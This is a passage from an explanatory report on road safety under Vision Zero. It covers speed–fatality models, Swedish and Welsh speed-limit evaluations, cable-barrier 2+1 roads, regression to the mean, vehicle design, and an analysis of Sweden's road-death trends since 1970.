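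Suppose 100 people a year die on roads where traffic averages 80 km/h. If the average falls to 75 km/h, a drop of about 6%, the model predicts 70 deaths a year, or 30% fewer, because 75/80 raised to the power 5.5 is about 0.70.

A rival formula, the exponential model, uses the difference between the two speeds instead of their ratio:

deaths after = deaths before × e^(0.08 × change in km/h)

The exponential model predicts 67 deaths for every 100 before when the average speed falls by 5 km/h, whatever the starting speed. The power model gives a similar figure on a rural road, so the choice of model hardly matters there, but it matters a great deal in a town. If the average falls from 35 to 30 km/h, the power model predicts only 43 deaths for every 100 before.

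Both models fit the data very well, but there are only 18 estimates for deaths, all from roads where traffic averaged at least 50 km/h, so neither model has much support on slow streets. Some estimates from the fastest roads are implausibly large and imply that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths. Elvik and colleagues therefore based the figure of 5.5 on roads with speeds of 95 km/h or less.

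Researchers have found no sign that speed matters less as cars improve. They suggest that safety systems may even make small differences in speed more important, because a car with good emergency braking might avoid a crash at 50 km/h that it could not avoid at 55 km/h.

### Sweden's new limits from 2008

In 2008 and 2009 Sweden changed the speed limits on about 20,500 km of road, roughly a fifth of the state network. It added 80, 100 and 120 km/h to the existing rural limits of 70, 90 and 110. Most of the affected length was two-lane road with a low safety standard, where the limit fell from 90 to 80. The limit on some good motorways rose from 110 to 120. The government wanted limits to match the safety of each road, but it also told the road administration to consider accessibility, the environment and regional development. Roads that mattered more to the local economy got higher limits.

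Anna Vadeby, Forsman and colleagues at the research institute VTI evaluated the change by comparing how casualties changed on the affected roads and on roads whose limits had stayed the same. They allowed for changes in traffic and left out roads that had received other measures, such as cameras. There was no extra policing. The table gives their main results, with 95% margins of error for casualties, as Vadeby reported them to the International Transport Forum.

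| Change of limit | Mean speed | Deaths | Killed or seriously injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural roads, 90 to 80 km/h | −3.1 km/h | −41% (±15) | −7% (±9) |
| Rural roads, 70 to 80 km/h | +0.2 km/h | +44% (±137) | −4% (±29) |
| Motorways, 110 to 120 km/h | +3.4 km/h | −20% (±76) | +128% (±61) |

By this estimate, the lower limit on the 90 km/h roads saved about 14 lives a year, and all the changes together saved about 17. On motorways, about 15 more people a year were seriously injured.

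The 41% fall in deaths is larger than the drop in traffic speed, from 87.7 to 84.7 km/h, can easily explain. For that change in speed, the forum calculated a 13% fall in deaths using the power model with an older exponent and 18% using the exponential model. The power model's newer exponent of 5.5 gives about 17%. Regression to the mean, which the control group does not fully correct for, may account for part of the gap. The combined number of people killed and seriously injured fell by about as much as the models predict. If the true reduction in deaths was 17%, the lower limit saved about six lives a year on these roads, which is still worthwhile for the cost of new signs. ScienceNordic adds that the result may not apply to other roads, since Sweden mostly chose ones with poor safety.

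The speeds also show that drivers respond weakly to a change in the posted limit. Where the limit fell from 90 to 80 km/h, average speed dropped by only 3 km/h, from just within the old limit to almost 5 km/h over the new one. Where the limit rose from 70 to 80 km/h, traffic averaged about 85 km/h both before and after.

### The Welsh 20 mph default

In September 2023 Wales lowered the default limit on "restricted roads", mostly lit streets in built-up areas, from 30 to 20 mph (32 km/h). This raised the share of Welsh roads with a 20 mph limit from 2% to 37%. England and Scotland left the decision to each highway authority, which makes them a useful comparison.

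Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) compares the year to June 2023 with the calendar year 2024. It groups 20 mph and 30 mph roads together, so that the same streets appear in both periods.

| Change on 20 and 30 mph roads | Wales | England | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury collisions | −22.5% | −4.7% | +1.5% |
| All casualties | −23.8% | −5.2% | +3.1% |
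| Killed or seriously injured | −11.0% | +0.3% | +8.0% |

If Welsh collisions would otherwise have followed the English trend, Wales had about 19% fewer than expected. The comparison does not include speeds, but the exponential model for injury crashes (coefficient 0.06) predicts a reduction of that size if traffic slowed by about 3.4 km/h, or 2 mph, which would be a plausible response to a limit 10 mph lower.

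Collisions on other Welsh roads fell by only 0.2%, so there is little sign that collisions moved there. The figures for serious injuries are less reliable, because one of the four Welsh police forces, Dyfed-Powys, switched in 2023 to a recording system that identifies more serious injuries. Adjusting for this changes the fall in the number of people killed or seriously injured on 20 and 30 mph roads from 11.0% to 17.4%.

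The early evidence favours the policy, but it covers little more than one year and is not adjusted for changes in traffic. Transport for Wales, which monitors the scheme, considers that a robust assessment needs at least three years of collision data. The Welsh Government plans to publish its final evaluation in 2029.

### Travel time, compliance and the limits in use

The main objection to lower limits is that journeys take longer. For one driver the delay is often small. A 50 km journey on Sweden's former 90 km/h roads takes about 73 seconds longer than before, based on measured speeds. For the country as a whole, the industry body Transportföretagen estimates in *Fler timmar i bil* that limit reductions between 2011 and 2020 cost about 1 billion kronor a year for cars and 319 million for heavy vehicles, though it acknowledges that the safety benefits have to be set against this. In a trial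 of new limits in Swedish towns, Hydén, Jonsson and colleagues found in *Nya hastighetsgränser i tätort* that traffic slowed by 1.6 km/h on average and journeys took about 5% longer. They expected the drop in speed to reduce casualties by almost 10%.

This objection has shaped Swedish policy, despite the principle that safety comes before time. In *Reduced default speed limits in built-up areas in Sweden*, the government agency Transport Analysis recommended lowering the default limit in built-up areas to 40 km/h. It acknowledged that 30 km/h would do more for safety but preferred 40 to offset the loss of travel time.

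Poor compliance is the other common complaint. Oslo lowered the winter limit on three main roads from 80 to 60 km/h in 2004 to reduce air pollution. Average speed fell only from 76 to 71 km/h, but injury crashes fell by 28% after corrections. The police opposed the limit and did not enforce it, the effect on speed faded on at least one of the roads, and the city dropped the scheme in 2011 after lawyers concluded that it had no legal basis. A lower limit can therefore save lives even when most drivers break it, but far fewer than if they obeyed it. By one Norwegian estimate, deaths would fall by about 20% if everyone kept to the existing limits. Speed cameras and in-car speed assistance can achieve part of that reduction.

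No country applies the original limits fully. In 2017 nearly all the countries in the International Transport Forum's safety data group had an urban default of 50 km/h, and rural limits outside motorways were typically between 80 and 100. The Netherlands had a 30 km/h limit on 70% of its urban roads, and some cities, such as Helsinki, have gone further than their national governments. The International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Report 2021* lists Sweden's limits as 30–50 km/h on urban roads and 60–100 on rural ones. Swedish guidance for towns, reproduced in Vadeby's *Results*, rates 30, 50 and 70 km/h as "high" safety for the three kinds of crash, and 40, 60 and 80 as "medium".

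Trafikverket requires any undivided rural road with a limit above 80 km/h and more than 2,000 vehicles a day to either get a median barrier or have its limit lowered to 80. When it announced a round of reductions in 2016, it expected them to prevent seven deaths and 30 serious injuries a year, according to The Local's *Sweden to reduce speed limit in bid to cut accidents* (2016). Trafikverket's spokesperson said the agency would have preferred to build more divided roads and keep the limit at 90.

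## Building roads and vehicles that tolerate mistakes

On an undivided main road, a driver who falls asleep or looks down at a phone can drift into the path of an oncoming lorry. A road authority can lower the speed limit there, as Sweden did on many of its 90 km/h roads, or it can put a barrier between the two directions. The barrier costs far more than new signs, but traffic doesn't have to slow down. Engineers also have designs for other common errors, such as misjudging a gap at a junction or running off the road. A few of these designs make the error less likely, but most limit the harm when it happens.

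### 2+1 roads with cable barriers

In the 1990s Sweden had about 3,700 km of wide two-lane main road, most of it 13 metres across. Almost 100 people a year died there, nearly a quarter of all deaths on the national road network, according to *Evaluation of 2+1-roads with cable barriers* (Carlsson 2009), a final report from the research institute VTI. Vadeby attributes more than 70% of the deaths on these roads to head-on and run-off-road crashes.

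A road thirteen metres wide has room for three lanes and a narrow barrier. On a 2+1 road, the middle lane serves one direction for a few kilometres and then the other, so drivers in both directions get regular chances to overtake. Steel cables on posts separate the opposing lanes. A car that drifts into the barrier hits the cables, which bend and absorb much of the energy of the impact.

The first 2+1 road opened in 1998, and by 2016 Sweden had about 2,900 km of them. *Road safety measures on Swedish roads* (Löfqvist, 2019), a Trafikverket presentation, puts the cost of converting an ordinary two-lane road in good condition at £325,000 to £500,000 per km. Extra upkeep, including barrier repairs, adds about £1,500 per km a year.

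Carlsson compared casualty rates on the rebuilt roads with the normal rates for wide roads without a barrier. The table gives his results as reproduced in *The Swedish 2+1 with wire rope median*, a case study by iRAP, a charity that rates road safety. The expressways in the table have no level junctions and are closed to slow vehicles and cyclists.

| Road type and speed limit | Fall in killed or seriously injured per distance travelled | Same, excluding junctions |
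|---|---|---|
| 2+1 road with barrier, 90 km/h | 63% | 74% |
| 2+1 road with barrier, 110 km/h | 39% | 46% |
| 2+1 expressway with barrier, 90 km/h | 62% | 66% |
| 2+1 expressway with barrier, 110 km/h | 57% | 56% |
| 2+1 road with painted median only, 90 km/h | 31% | 39% |

Separating traffic with paint achieved about half as much as using cable barriers at the same speed limit, so the barrier matters more than the extra lane. A 110 km/h limit on ordinary 2+1 roads reduced the benefit by more than a third.

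Deaths alone fell by 77%, according to Vadeby's summary of the evaluation, but the total number of injury crashes hardly changed. Cars hit the cables fairly often, and drivers apparently made mistakes about as often as before. Average speed at the 90 km/h limit rose by about 2 km/h. The main drawback for drivers was that the road lost about 15% of its capacity at the busiest times.

Löfqvist credits the whole programme with preventing about 50 deaths a year. If the average conversion cost £400,000 per km, 2,900 km cost about £1.2 billion. Over 30 years, including upkeep, that is roughly £0.9 million per death prevented, before counting any injuries prevented. The earlier worked example valued a prevented death at €3 million, which is much higher, so a cost–benefit analyst would probably have approved most of these barriers too. But Sweden began with wide, dangerous roads. Nævestad and colleagues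 report that Norway still has roads suitable for median barriers, but that preventing each death or serious injury there would be very expensive.

Since 2009 Sweden has also built barriers on roads only about 9 metres wide, with fewer places to overtake. Vadeby and Björketun (2016), in *Säker framkomlighet*, studied 15 such stretches, about 105 km in all. Nobody died between junctions after the rebuilding. The number of people killed or seriously injured there per distance travelled fell by 71% and injury crashes by 36%, although the speed limit had risen from 90 to 100 km/h on all but one of the stretches.

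Their headline figure is a 62% fall in deaths and serious injuries on these roads, including junctions. This excludes one junction crash that seriously injured six people, in which police suspected the driver of drinking. Including it reduces the fall to 44%, plus or minus 28 percentage points. Excluding the crash is statistically reasonable because it would otherwise dominate a small sample. But the Swedish rules also make designers responsible for preventing deaths caused by drunk drivers, and barriers between junctions don't prevent crashes at junctions.

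Löfqvist reports that motorcyclists' risk of death or serious injury is 40–50% lower on 2+1 roads with cable barriers, presumably because riders also benefit from having no oncoming traffic. Motorcyclists object to these barriers because the cables and posts can maim a rider who slides into them. Since 2015, Swedish guidelines have required softer barriers with no sharp edges or posts sticking up above the beam.

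### The 79% figure

Popular accounts often say that 2+1 roads cut deaths by 79%. The magazine Asterisk, for example, gives this figure for 1998 to 2007, compared with roads that did not get the design. Those years match Carlsson's evaluation, which began in 1998 and wound down in 2006–2007. Vadeby gives 77% for the same evaluation and Löfqvist rounds to 80%, so the 79% very probably comes from the same data. The differences between these figures mean little. An earlier Swedish estimate of about 80% rested on only 11 deaths on the rebuilt roads, so one more death would have lowered it by almost two percentage points.

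The figure is a reasonable estimate for deaths on Sweden's wide roads, but not for serious injuries, which fell less, or for barriers in general. Similar claims can grow as people repeat them. For example, *There are worse things to hit than a barrier*, a leaflet from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), credits side and median barriers with cutting deaths by "up to 90%" and cites an article by Roger Johansson, who helped to design Vision Zero.

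### Regression to the mean

Sweden installed its first median barrier in the summer of 1998 on a stretch of road with a history of many fatal crashes, according to Trafikverket's *Median Barriers*. That history made the stretch a sensible place for a barrier, but it also makes the barrier's effect hard to measure, because fatal crashes there might have fallen even without it.

Imagine 100 identical stretches of road, each averaging two serious crashes every five years. In any five-year period, about five of them will have at least five crashes by chance, for a total of around 27 on those stretches. The road authority puts barriers on those five. Without barriers, they would have had about 10 crashes in the next period, because their true average was still two each. If the barriers prevent half of these, five crashes remain. A simple before-and-after comparison shows a fall from 27 to 5, or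 81%, even though the barriers prevented only 50% of the crashes that would otherwise have happened.

Roads differ, so a bad record may also reflect real danger. The usual correction is the empirical Bayes method, which combines a site's own record with the average for similar roads. Suppose a stretch had six serious crashes and similar roads averaged two. If analysts give the average a weight of 70% and the site's own record 30%, they would expect 3.2 crashes in the next period without any changes to the road. A barrier that reduces crashes to 1.6 therefore halves the expected number, whereas comparing 1.6 with the original six would suggest a 73% reduction. The average gets more weight when crashes are few and when roads of the same type differ little.

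Analysts also have to remove the general trend, which they do with a control group. On the narrow 2+1 roads, the rate of deaths and serious injuries between junctions fell by 80%. Over the same years, the corresponding rate on rural state roads in general fell by 29%, so Vadeby and Björketun estimate that the rebuilding itself reduced the rate by 71%. Correcting for regression to the mean did not change this estimate, because the roads had been only slightly worse than normal beforehand.

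The correction can also increase a measure's estimated effect. For 2+1 roads with only a painted and rumble-stripped median, the estimate rose from 29% to 44%, because these roads had unusually few serious casualties before the change and the number would probably have risen anyway.

Carlsson's comparison with normal rates mostly avoids regression to the mean, since it does not depend on how bad a particular stretch had been before it was rebuilt. It does assume that the rebuilt roads were otherwise typical. Nævestad and colleagues cite a statistical model of Norway's main roads in which the risk of death or serious injury was 66% lower on roads with a median barrier than on otherwise similar roads. Regression to the mean cannot explain much of the effect, since different methods in two countries gave results of this size.

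### Roundabouts

A driver who misjudges a gap at a crossroads or misses a red light can hit the side of another car at full speed. At a roundabout, everyone has to give way on entry and steer around a central island, which keeps collisions to survivable speeds and angles. A meta-analysis by Elvik, cited by Nævestad and colleagues, found that converting junctions to roundabouts reduced deaths by just over 70%.

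Roundabouts do not benefit all road users equally. *Vision zero: a toolkit for road safety in the modern era* (Kim, Muennig and Rosen, 2017) cites one study in which roundabouts increased injury crashes involving cyclists by 27%, and another in which replacing traffic lights with roundabouts increased injury crashes among pedestrians, cyclists, moped riders and motorcyclists by 28%. Small roundabouts seem safer for pedestrians. At single-lane roundabouts in Sweden, pedestrian crashes were a quarter to a third of the predicted number. A city with many cyclists therefore has reason to keep roundabouts small and to give cyclists separate paths around them.

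### Forgiving roadsides

A forgiving roadside either has no hard objects close to the road, such as the lamp-post foundation on the E4, or has a barrier in front of them. *Sustainable & Safe*, a World Resources Institute report, cites a survey of nearly 250,000 km of road in 60 countries. More than half of the roadsides had hard objects close to the road with no barrier in front of them. More than 60% of the busy high-speed roads had only a painted line between vehicles approaching each other at over 70 km/h.

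The risk of injury in a crash depends heavily on what the car hits. In a study that Kim and colleagues describe, cars that hit a concrete median barrier had 39% lower odds of injury than cars that hit a tree, pole or similar object. The odds were 65% lower for a steel guardrail and 78–85% lower for a cable barrier.

However, vehicles can also crash into the barriers themselves. Kim and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Elvik in which median barriers raised the number of crashes by 30% and lowered the chance of a fatal injury in each crash by 20%. Together, these figures imply about 4% more deaths (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04), the opposite of the Swedish result. The results probably differ because a barrier in a wide grass median takes up space in which a driver could have recovered, while a driver who hits the barrier on a 13-metre road would otherwise have crossed into oncoming traffic. An authority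 that already has plenty of open space may do better to clear it of obstacles than to install a barrier.

### Cycle tracks and cyclists who fall alone

A separate cycle track protects cyclists when a driver fails to look or when they wobble into the path of a car. Taken strictly, the Dutch principle of homogeneity requires separate networks for pedestrians, cyclists, light vehicles and heavy vehicles. No country has done this. The Netherlands has mostly given cyclists and pedestrians separate spaces, while in Norway they commonly share a path. In the 60-country survey, 88% of roads with cyclists and traffic above 40 km/h had no cycle facilities.

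Separating cyclists from cars does not help a cyclist who slips on ice. *Revisiting what Sweden means by Vision Zero* (Eveby and Håkansson, 2024) reports that cyclists falling alone and rear-end car crashes together account for just over half of serious injuries in Swedish traffic. Pedestrians who slip and fall would be the largest group if the statistics counted them.

Vision Zero's original speed thresholds do not help people who fall while walking or cycling without being hit by a vehicle. They need potholes filled, ice cleared and the winter's grit swept up in spring before bicycles skid on it, as well as helmets for the falls that still happen. Eveby and Håkansson find that poor upkeep of municipal streets and paths mainly harms pedestrians and cyclists. Neglecting maintenance can therefore take away part of the benefit of even an excellent network of cycle tracks.

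### Layouts that make the right speed obvious

Engineers used to make roads wide and straight to give drivers room to correct a mistake, but drivers responded by going faster. The Dutch idea of a self-explaining road is to use the road's design to lower speeds. Driving at 50 km/h feels wrong on a narrow street with bends, trees and raised crossings, so drivers slow down without thinking about the sign.

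Engineers narrowed the road at one Swedish bus stop to an hourglass shape, and average speed fell from 51 to 40 km/h. Lowering the speed limit from 90 to 80 km/h in Sweden reduced speeds by only 3 km/h, though on a very different kind of road. Speed humps also slow traffic, and in a study cited by Kim and colleagues, they reduced injury collisions by 44%, about twice as much as speed cameras did.

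Redesigning a whole street can do more. San Diego cut La Jolla Boulevard from five lanes to two and added roundabouts, parking and cycle lanes. Asterisk reports that average speed fell from 40–45 mph to 19 mph and crashes fell by 90%, while traffic dropped only from 23,000 to 22,000 vehicles a day. The crash figure has no comparison group, so the true effect may be smaller, but a halving of speed is unlikely to be due to chance.

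These layouts prevent errors. In 2021 Ann Williamson, an Australian researcher, criticised the Safe System approach for neglecting error prevention. Her criticism fits the 2+1 roads, which left the number of injury crashes almost unchanged. Swedish experience with rumble strips suggests why engineers chose to reduce the harm from errors rather than prevent them. The strips, grooves milled along the centre line, alert drifting drivers with noise. After correction for regression to the mean, Vadeby and Björketun found that the strips reduced deaths and serious injuries by 15% on two-lane roads, while a barrier on the narrow 2+1 roads reduced them by 71%. The roads differed in other ways, but the gap is too wide for those differences to explain all of it.

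For head-on crashes, physically stopping the car works much better than warning the driver. But a road authority can add rumble strips whenever it resurfaces a road, and by the end of 2015 Sweden had them on about 5,100 km, many times the length of its narrow 2+1 roads. Williamson's criticism is strongest where designers have no good way to limit the harm from a mistake, such as when a cyclist slips on ice.

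### Safer vehicles

Cars now prevent some errors and reduce the damage from others. Electronic stability control detects when a car starts to skid and brakes individual wheels to bring it back in line. Automatic emergency braking detects an obstacle ahead and brakes if the driver does not. The case for Sweden's 80 km/h limit depends on this technology.

Seat-belt reminders increased belt use where persuasion could not. In the mid-1990s, most people in Sweden wore seat belts, but only 40% of the car occupants killed there had been wearing one. Researchers found that most people who didn't wear belts were in favour of them, so more information would hardly help. Car makers and researchers developed a reminder instead, and the European crash-test programme began to reward cars that had one. In a 2008 study, 97.5% of drivers wore a belt in cars with the reminder, compared with 85.8% in cars without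 it.

Intelligent speed assistance could do the same for speeding. Eveby and Håkansson describe three versions. An open system warns the driver with a sound or a vibration, a half-open one makes the accelerator harder to press, and a closed one prevents the car from exceeding the limit. Since 2024 the European Union has required new cars to have a system that warns the driver but cannot prevent speeding, and the driver can switch it off. Nævestad and colleagues see no sensible reason for a car to be able to exceed the limit. They point out that the technology is more than 30 years old and that manufacturers are still allowed to sell cars capable of well over 200 km/h.

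Regulators have also done almost nothing about the weight of cars. Suppose a 1,000 kg car and a 2,000 kg car, each travelling at 70 km/h, meet head-on and stay locked together. The light car's speed changes by about 93 km/h and the heavy car's by about 47 km/h. If both weighed the same, each car's speed would change by 70 km/h. The difference in weight therefore reduces the heavy car's change in speed by about 23 km/h and increases the light car's by the same amount, which is why Nævestad and colleagues call the growth in car weight a zero-sum game. They suggest that all passenger cars could weigh between 800 and 1,000 kg.

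That would be a drastic change for car makers, and no single country could easily impose it. Changing the shape of the front is more promising. Many SUVs have a high, vertical front that is especially dangerous to pedestrians, and no rule limits this danger. Oslo's newer trams have a rounded, sloping front meant to push a pedestrian aside, with little clearance underneath to keep the person from going under. Even this can fail. In three accidents on Bergen's light rail, people got under a tram and were crushed to death.

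### Driverless cars

A driverless car removes the human driver's errors, but its software can make errors of its own. Kim and colleagues warned in 2017 that such cars might have trouble detecting small objects, including the cables of a median barrier.

A fault in self-driving software can affect every car in a fleet at once, whereas a human driver's mistake is usually limited to that driver. The operator can also fix the fault in every car at once, which no government can do with human drivers' mistakes.

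Driverless taxis already operate in several American cities, but Nævestad and colleagues expect it to be many years before driverless cars are common. Until then, most vehicles will have human drivers, so roads will still need barriers.

### How the effects combine

The percentages for different measures cannot simply be added. Elvik (2023), in *What would a road safety policy fully consistent with safe system principles*, estimated how many road deaths Norway would prevent by fully applying the approach in each of five areas by itself: speed limits, road design, road maintenance, vehicle safety and obedience to traffic law. The savings added up to 103 deaths, more than the average of 97 a year that Norway had from 2018 to 2021.

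Preventing 103 deaths out of 97 is impossible. The sum counts some people twice, because a driver whom a median barrier saves might also have survived at a lower speed. The solution is to multiply the shares of deaths that each measure leaves behind:

deaths remaining = 97 × (share left by measure 1) × (share left by measure 2) × …

Of 97 deaths, safer roads alone would prevent 17 and leave 80, or 80/97 of the total. Suppose a second measure alone would prevent 30 and leave 67/97. Together they would leave 97 × 80/97 × 67/97, or about 55 deaths. The second measure would then prevent about 25 deaths instead of 30, because safer roads leave fewer to prevent.

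This formula assumes that each measure prevents the same percentage of the deaths that would otherwise occur, whether or not other measures are already in place. If two measures would mostly save the same people, their combined effect is smaller than the formula gives. Nævestad and colleagues, who include Elvik, therefore estimate that between 28 and 46 deaths a year would remain, a reduction of 53–71%.

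They think Norway could cut road deaths below the calculated range of 28 to 46 a year. The calculation assumes that some drivers would still break the lower speed limits, that cars would become no safer than the best one on sale today, and that their weight and shape would stay unregulated. If those risks were regulated too, they think Norway could in principle get down to between 10 and 20 deaths a year, though never to zero. The range of 10 to 20 is a judgement, not the result of a calculation. Even reaching 28 to 46 would require steps that no country has taken, such as a limit of 30 km/h wherever cars mix with pedestrians or cyclists.

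## Judging Sweden's record since 1997

Sweden has followed Vision Zero longer than any other country. In 1997, when parliament adopted the policy, 547 people died on Swedish roads. In 2025 the number was 203, the lowest since the Second World War. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because deaths had been falling since 1970 and cars were getting safer everywhere.

### Deaths from 1970 to 2025

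Swedish road deaths peaked at 1,313 in 1965 and again in 1966. They fell to 1,077 in 1967, when Sweden switched to driving on the right after a four-year information campaign, but rose to 1,262 in 1968.

The table gives selected years since 1970. The early figures come mostly from Lieder's *Swedish Policy of Road Safety* (2018). Most of the later ones come from the International Transport Forum and the official statistics in *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026), published by the government agency Trafikanalys (Transport Analysis).

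| Year | Deaths | What the official count included |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,307 | Crash deaths only |
| 1983 | 758 | Crash deaths only |
| 1990 | 772 | Crash deaths only |
| 1997 | 547 | Crash deaths, suicides and deaths from illness |
| 2000 | 591 | Crash deaths, suicides and deaths from illness |
| 2005 | 440 | Crash deaths and suicides |
| 2010 | 266 | Crash deaths only |
| 2012 | 285 | Crash deaths only |
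| 2018 | 324 | Crash deaths only |
| 2019 | 221 | Crash deaths only |
| 2020 | 204 | Crash deaths only |
| 2023 | 229 | Crash deaths only |
| 2024 | 213 | Crash deaths only |
| 2025 | 203 | Crash deaths only |

The counting rules in the last column, set out in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025 Kvalitetsdeklaration* (2026), changed in 1994, 2003 and 2010, so the 1997 total is too high to compare directly with 1990 or 2012. Deaths among car occupants in 2000 give a rough idea of the difference. The official count was 393, but Strandroth (2015), in *Validation of a method to evaluate future impact of road safety interventions*, counted 332. If the gap of 61 is mainly suicides and deaths from illness, a comparable total for 1997 would be about 486.

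Early counts can also mislead. The promotional site Smart City Sweden announced that road deaths had fallen below 200 for the first time in 2021, but the final statistics show at least 200 in every year since the Second World War.

### Interim targets for 2007, 2020 and 2030

Sweden's target for 2007 was at most 270 deaths, but 471 people died that year. In 2009 parliament set a new target of halving deaths between 2007 and 2020, to at most 220. That implies a starting level of about 440, below the 471 deaths in 2007. Deaths fell to 266 in 2010, three years after the original deadline, but Sweden also stopped including suicides in the count that year.

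Sweden officially met its 2020 target of no more than 220 deaths, with 204. But driving fell by 7.1% that year, during the pandemic, and deaths fell by 7.7%, so the risk per kilometre hardly changed. At the previous year's traffic level, the same risk would have meant about 220 deaths. The starting level for the target had also included suicides, which the 2020 total did not. Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025) reports 21 traffic suicides in 2024, fewer than usual. Adding even that number to the 2020 total gives 225, so Sweden would probably have missed the target under the old counting rules.

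Sweden clearly missed two other goals for 2020. The European Union's aim of halving road deaths from their 2010 level meant at most 133 deaths in Sweden. Sweden also wanted 80% of traffic on state roads to keep to the speed limit, but only 49% did, about the same as in 1996.

Sweden's target for 2030 is at most 133 road deaths, half the 2017–19 average. Deaths would have to fall by about 8% a year for five years to reach that from 203. Since 2010 they have fallen by an average of less than 2% a year, and at that rate there would be about 185 deaths in 2030.

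Serious injuries are harder to judge. In 2014 the police recorded 2,395 people as seriously injured, while hospitals kept 8,101 for at least 24 hours after traffic accidents. For cyclists, the police figure was 8% of the hospital figure. Hospital admissions are a better guide, and they fell by 37% between 1990 and 2000 and by 29% between 2000 and 2010. On this measure Sweden progressed more slowly in the first full decade of Vision Zero than in the decade before, although admissions also depend on how readily hospitals keep patients overnight.

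### Rates of decline before and after 1997

Periods of different lengths are easier to compare as yearly rates:

yearly decline = 1 − (deaths at the end ÷ deaths at the start)^(1 ÷ number of years)

Lieder credits Vision Zero with a 48% fall in road deaths, from 547 in 1997 to 285 in 2012. This is an average fall of about 4.3% a year, with each year's percentage taken from the previous year's total.

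| Period | Deaths | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1983 | 1,307 to 758 | −4.1% |
| 1983–1990 | 758 to 772 | +0.3% |
| 1990–1997 | 772 to 547 | −4.8% |
| 1997–2000 | 547 to 591 | +2.6% |
| 2000–2010 | 591 to 266 | −7.7% |
| 2010–2025 | 266 to 203 | −1.8% |

Deaths have fallen by 3.5% a year since 1997, compared with 3.2% a year between 1970 and 1997. With the rough correction for suicides and illness, the decline was slower after 1997 (3.1% a year) than before (3.6%). Either way, the long-run decline did not clearly speed up.

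Road deaths did fall faster between 2000 and 2010. Traffic grew by 11% in that decade, so deaths per kilometre driven fell even faster, by 8.6% a year, compared with 3.4% a year in the 1990s. But the counting rules inflate the total for 2000, which exaggerates this contrast. With the same correction, deaths fell by about 6.7% a year from 2000 to 2010, the best decade under Vision Zero, only slightly faster than the 6.4% a year from 1990 to 1997, before the policy began.

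### Comparison with other countries

If Vision Zero was responsible for Sweden's progress, Sweden should have improved faster than countries without it. According to the European Commission's *National Road Safety Profile* (2021), Sweden's road death rate per inhabitant fell at the same pace as the EU's from 2001 to 2019. The Commission's *Country Profile Sweden* (2024) also reports similar falls in the number of deaths in Sweden and the EU between 2012 and 2020. Sweden has done worse than the EU since 2019. By 2025 its deaths had fallen by 8%, while the EU's had fallen by 15% according to the European Transport Safety Council's *20th Annual Road Safety Performance Index (PIN) Report* (2026).

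In 2019 Sweden had the lowest road death rate in the EU. It had improved only as fast as the EU average since 2001, so its rate must already have been far below the average in 2001, three years after its first 2+1 road opened. Sweden's ranking is therefore mostly due to what it did before Vision Zero.

The EU is an imperfect comparison group. It includes the Netherlands, which had its own Safe System programme, and countries that started with much higher death rates and could still make easy improvements, such as getting most drivers to wear seat belts. A country that has already made those improvements can't repeat them, so keeping pace from a low starting death rate is some achievement.

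Britain is closer to Sweden in wealth and safety, and in the decade to 2010 it had numerical targets but no Vision Zero. Its road deaths fell from 3,409 in 2000 to 1,850 in 2010, a drop of about 46%, or 5.9% a year. Sweden's fell by 55% as counted and by about 50% with the rough correction. Sweden did somewhat better, but Britain achieved most of the same percentage reduction with a more conventional policy.

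Progress then slowed in both countries. British deaths were only 10% lower in 2025 than in 2015, a fall of about 1% a year, according to Road Safety GB's *Figures confirm fall in road deaths in 2025* (2026). Sweden had 260 deaths in 2013, according to the trade magazine Global Highways (2014), and the number fell by an average of 2% a year from then to 2025. Across the other wealthy and middle-income countries in the International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* (2025), excluding the United States, deaths fell by 11.8% between 2014 and 2024. Sweden's slower progress was part of a wider trend, and its deaths still fell faster than Britain's.

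### Recessions, safer cars and the choice of years

Recessions make a simple before-and-after comparison less reliable. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Monthly Estimates* (2026) notes that both miles driven and deaths per mile fell during and after the American recession of 2008–09. Deaths per mile probably fell partly because people cut back first on riskier driving, such as nights out and trips by young drivers. Adjusting for miles driven therefore removes only part of a recession's effect.

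Sweden's two fastest falls in road deaths each included a recession, one in the first half of the 1990s and the other in 2008–09. Lieder blames the poor results of the late 1980s on an economic crisis, but in discussing car ownership he dates that crisis to the early 1990s, when deaths were falling. The timing fits the American pattern better than it fits his explanation.

The pandemic also distorts comparisons between countries. In 2020 traffic was about 21% below its 2017–19 average in Britain but only 7% below it in Sweden. A ranking by deaths that year would have made Britain look better because its traffic fell more. By 2024 Swedish traffic was within 1.3% of its 2017–19 average, so reduced driving explains little of the low death totals since then.

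Cars across Europe gained better crash protection and electronic stability control, whatever each country's road policy. This is a reason not to credit Vision Zero with all of Sweden's decline in road deaths. But Tingvall and others in Sweden had pushed for crash-test ratings that reward safer cars, and those ratings also benefited buyers elsewhere. If Swedish pressure improved cars across Europe, comparing Sweden with the EU understates what the policy achieved.

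Even the choice of years can decide whether Sweden's record looks good or bad. Deaths rose by 22% between 2010 and 2018 but fell by 17% between 2010 and 2019, and Swedish policy did not change enough in that one year to justify opposite judgments of it.

### The slow start and the fall of 2008–2010

Road deaths in Sweden rose from 547 in 1997 to 591 in 2000. Little of Vision Zero had been put into practice by then. The 2+1 programme had barely begun and had converted too few roads to have much effect on the national total. New safety equipment also takes years to spread, because most people drive cars that are several years old. Meanwhile, Sweden was recovering from its recession, and the number of cars was growing again.

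Sweden introduced several measures just before the sharp fall. A timeline from Trafikverket lists higher penalties for speeding in 2006, speed cameras in 2007, and new speed limits and management by objectives in 2008. The barrier programme had also grown. By October 2011 Sweden had converted more than 2,000 km of wide two-lane road, according to a presentation by Wengelin (2011).

Deaths fell by 205 between 2007 and 2010, from 471 to 266. Dropping suicides from the count probably accounts for at least 20 of that fall. Vadeby estimated that the new speed limits saved about 17 lives a year. If each kilometre of barrier saved as many lives as Trafikverket later estimated for the whole programme, three more years of building at the average pace since 1998 would have prevented about eight deaths a year. That leaves about 160 of the 205 to be explained by cameras, penalties, newer cars, the recession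 and chance.

Chance probably contributed to the low number of deaths in 2010. Deaths jumped again in 2011, and there were 285 in 2012, 19 more than in 2010. The total was still far below its level before 2008, so most of the improvement lasted, but using 2010 as the last year of a comparison overstates progress, and using it as the first year understates it.

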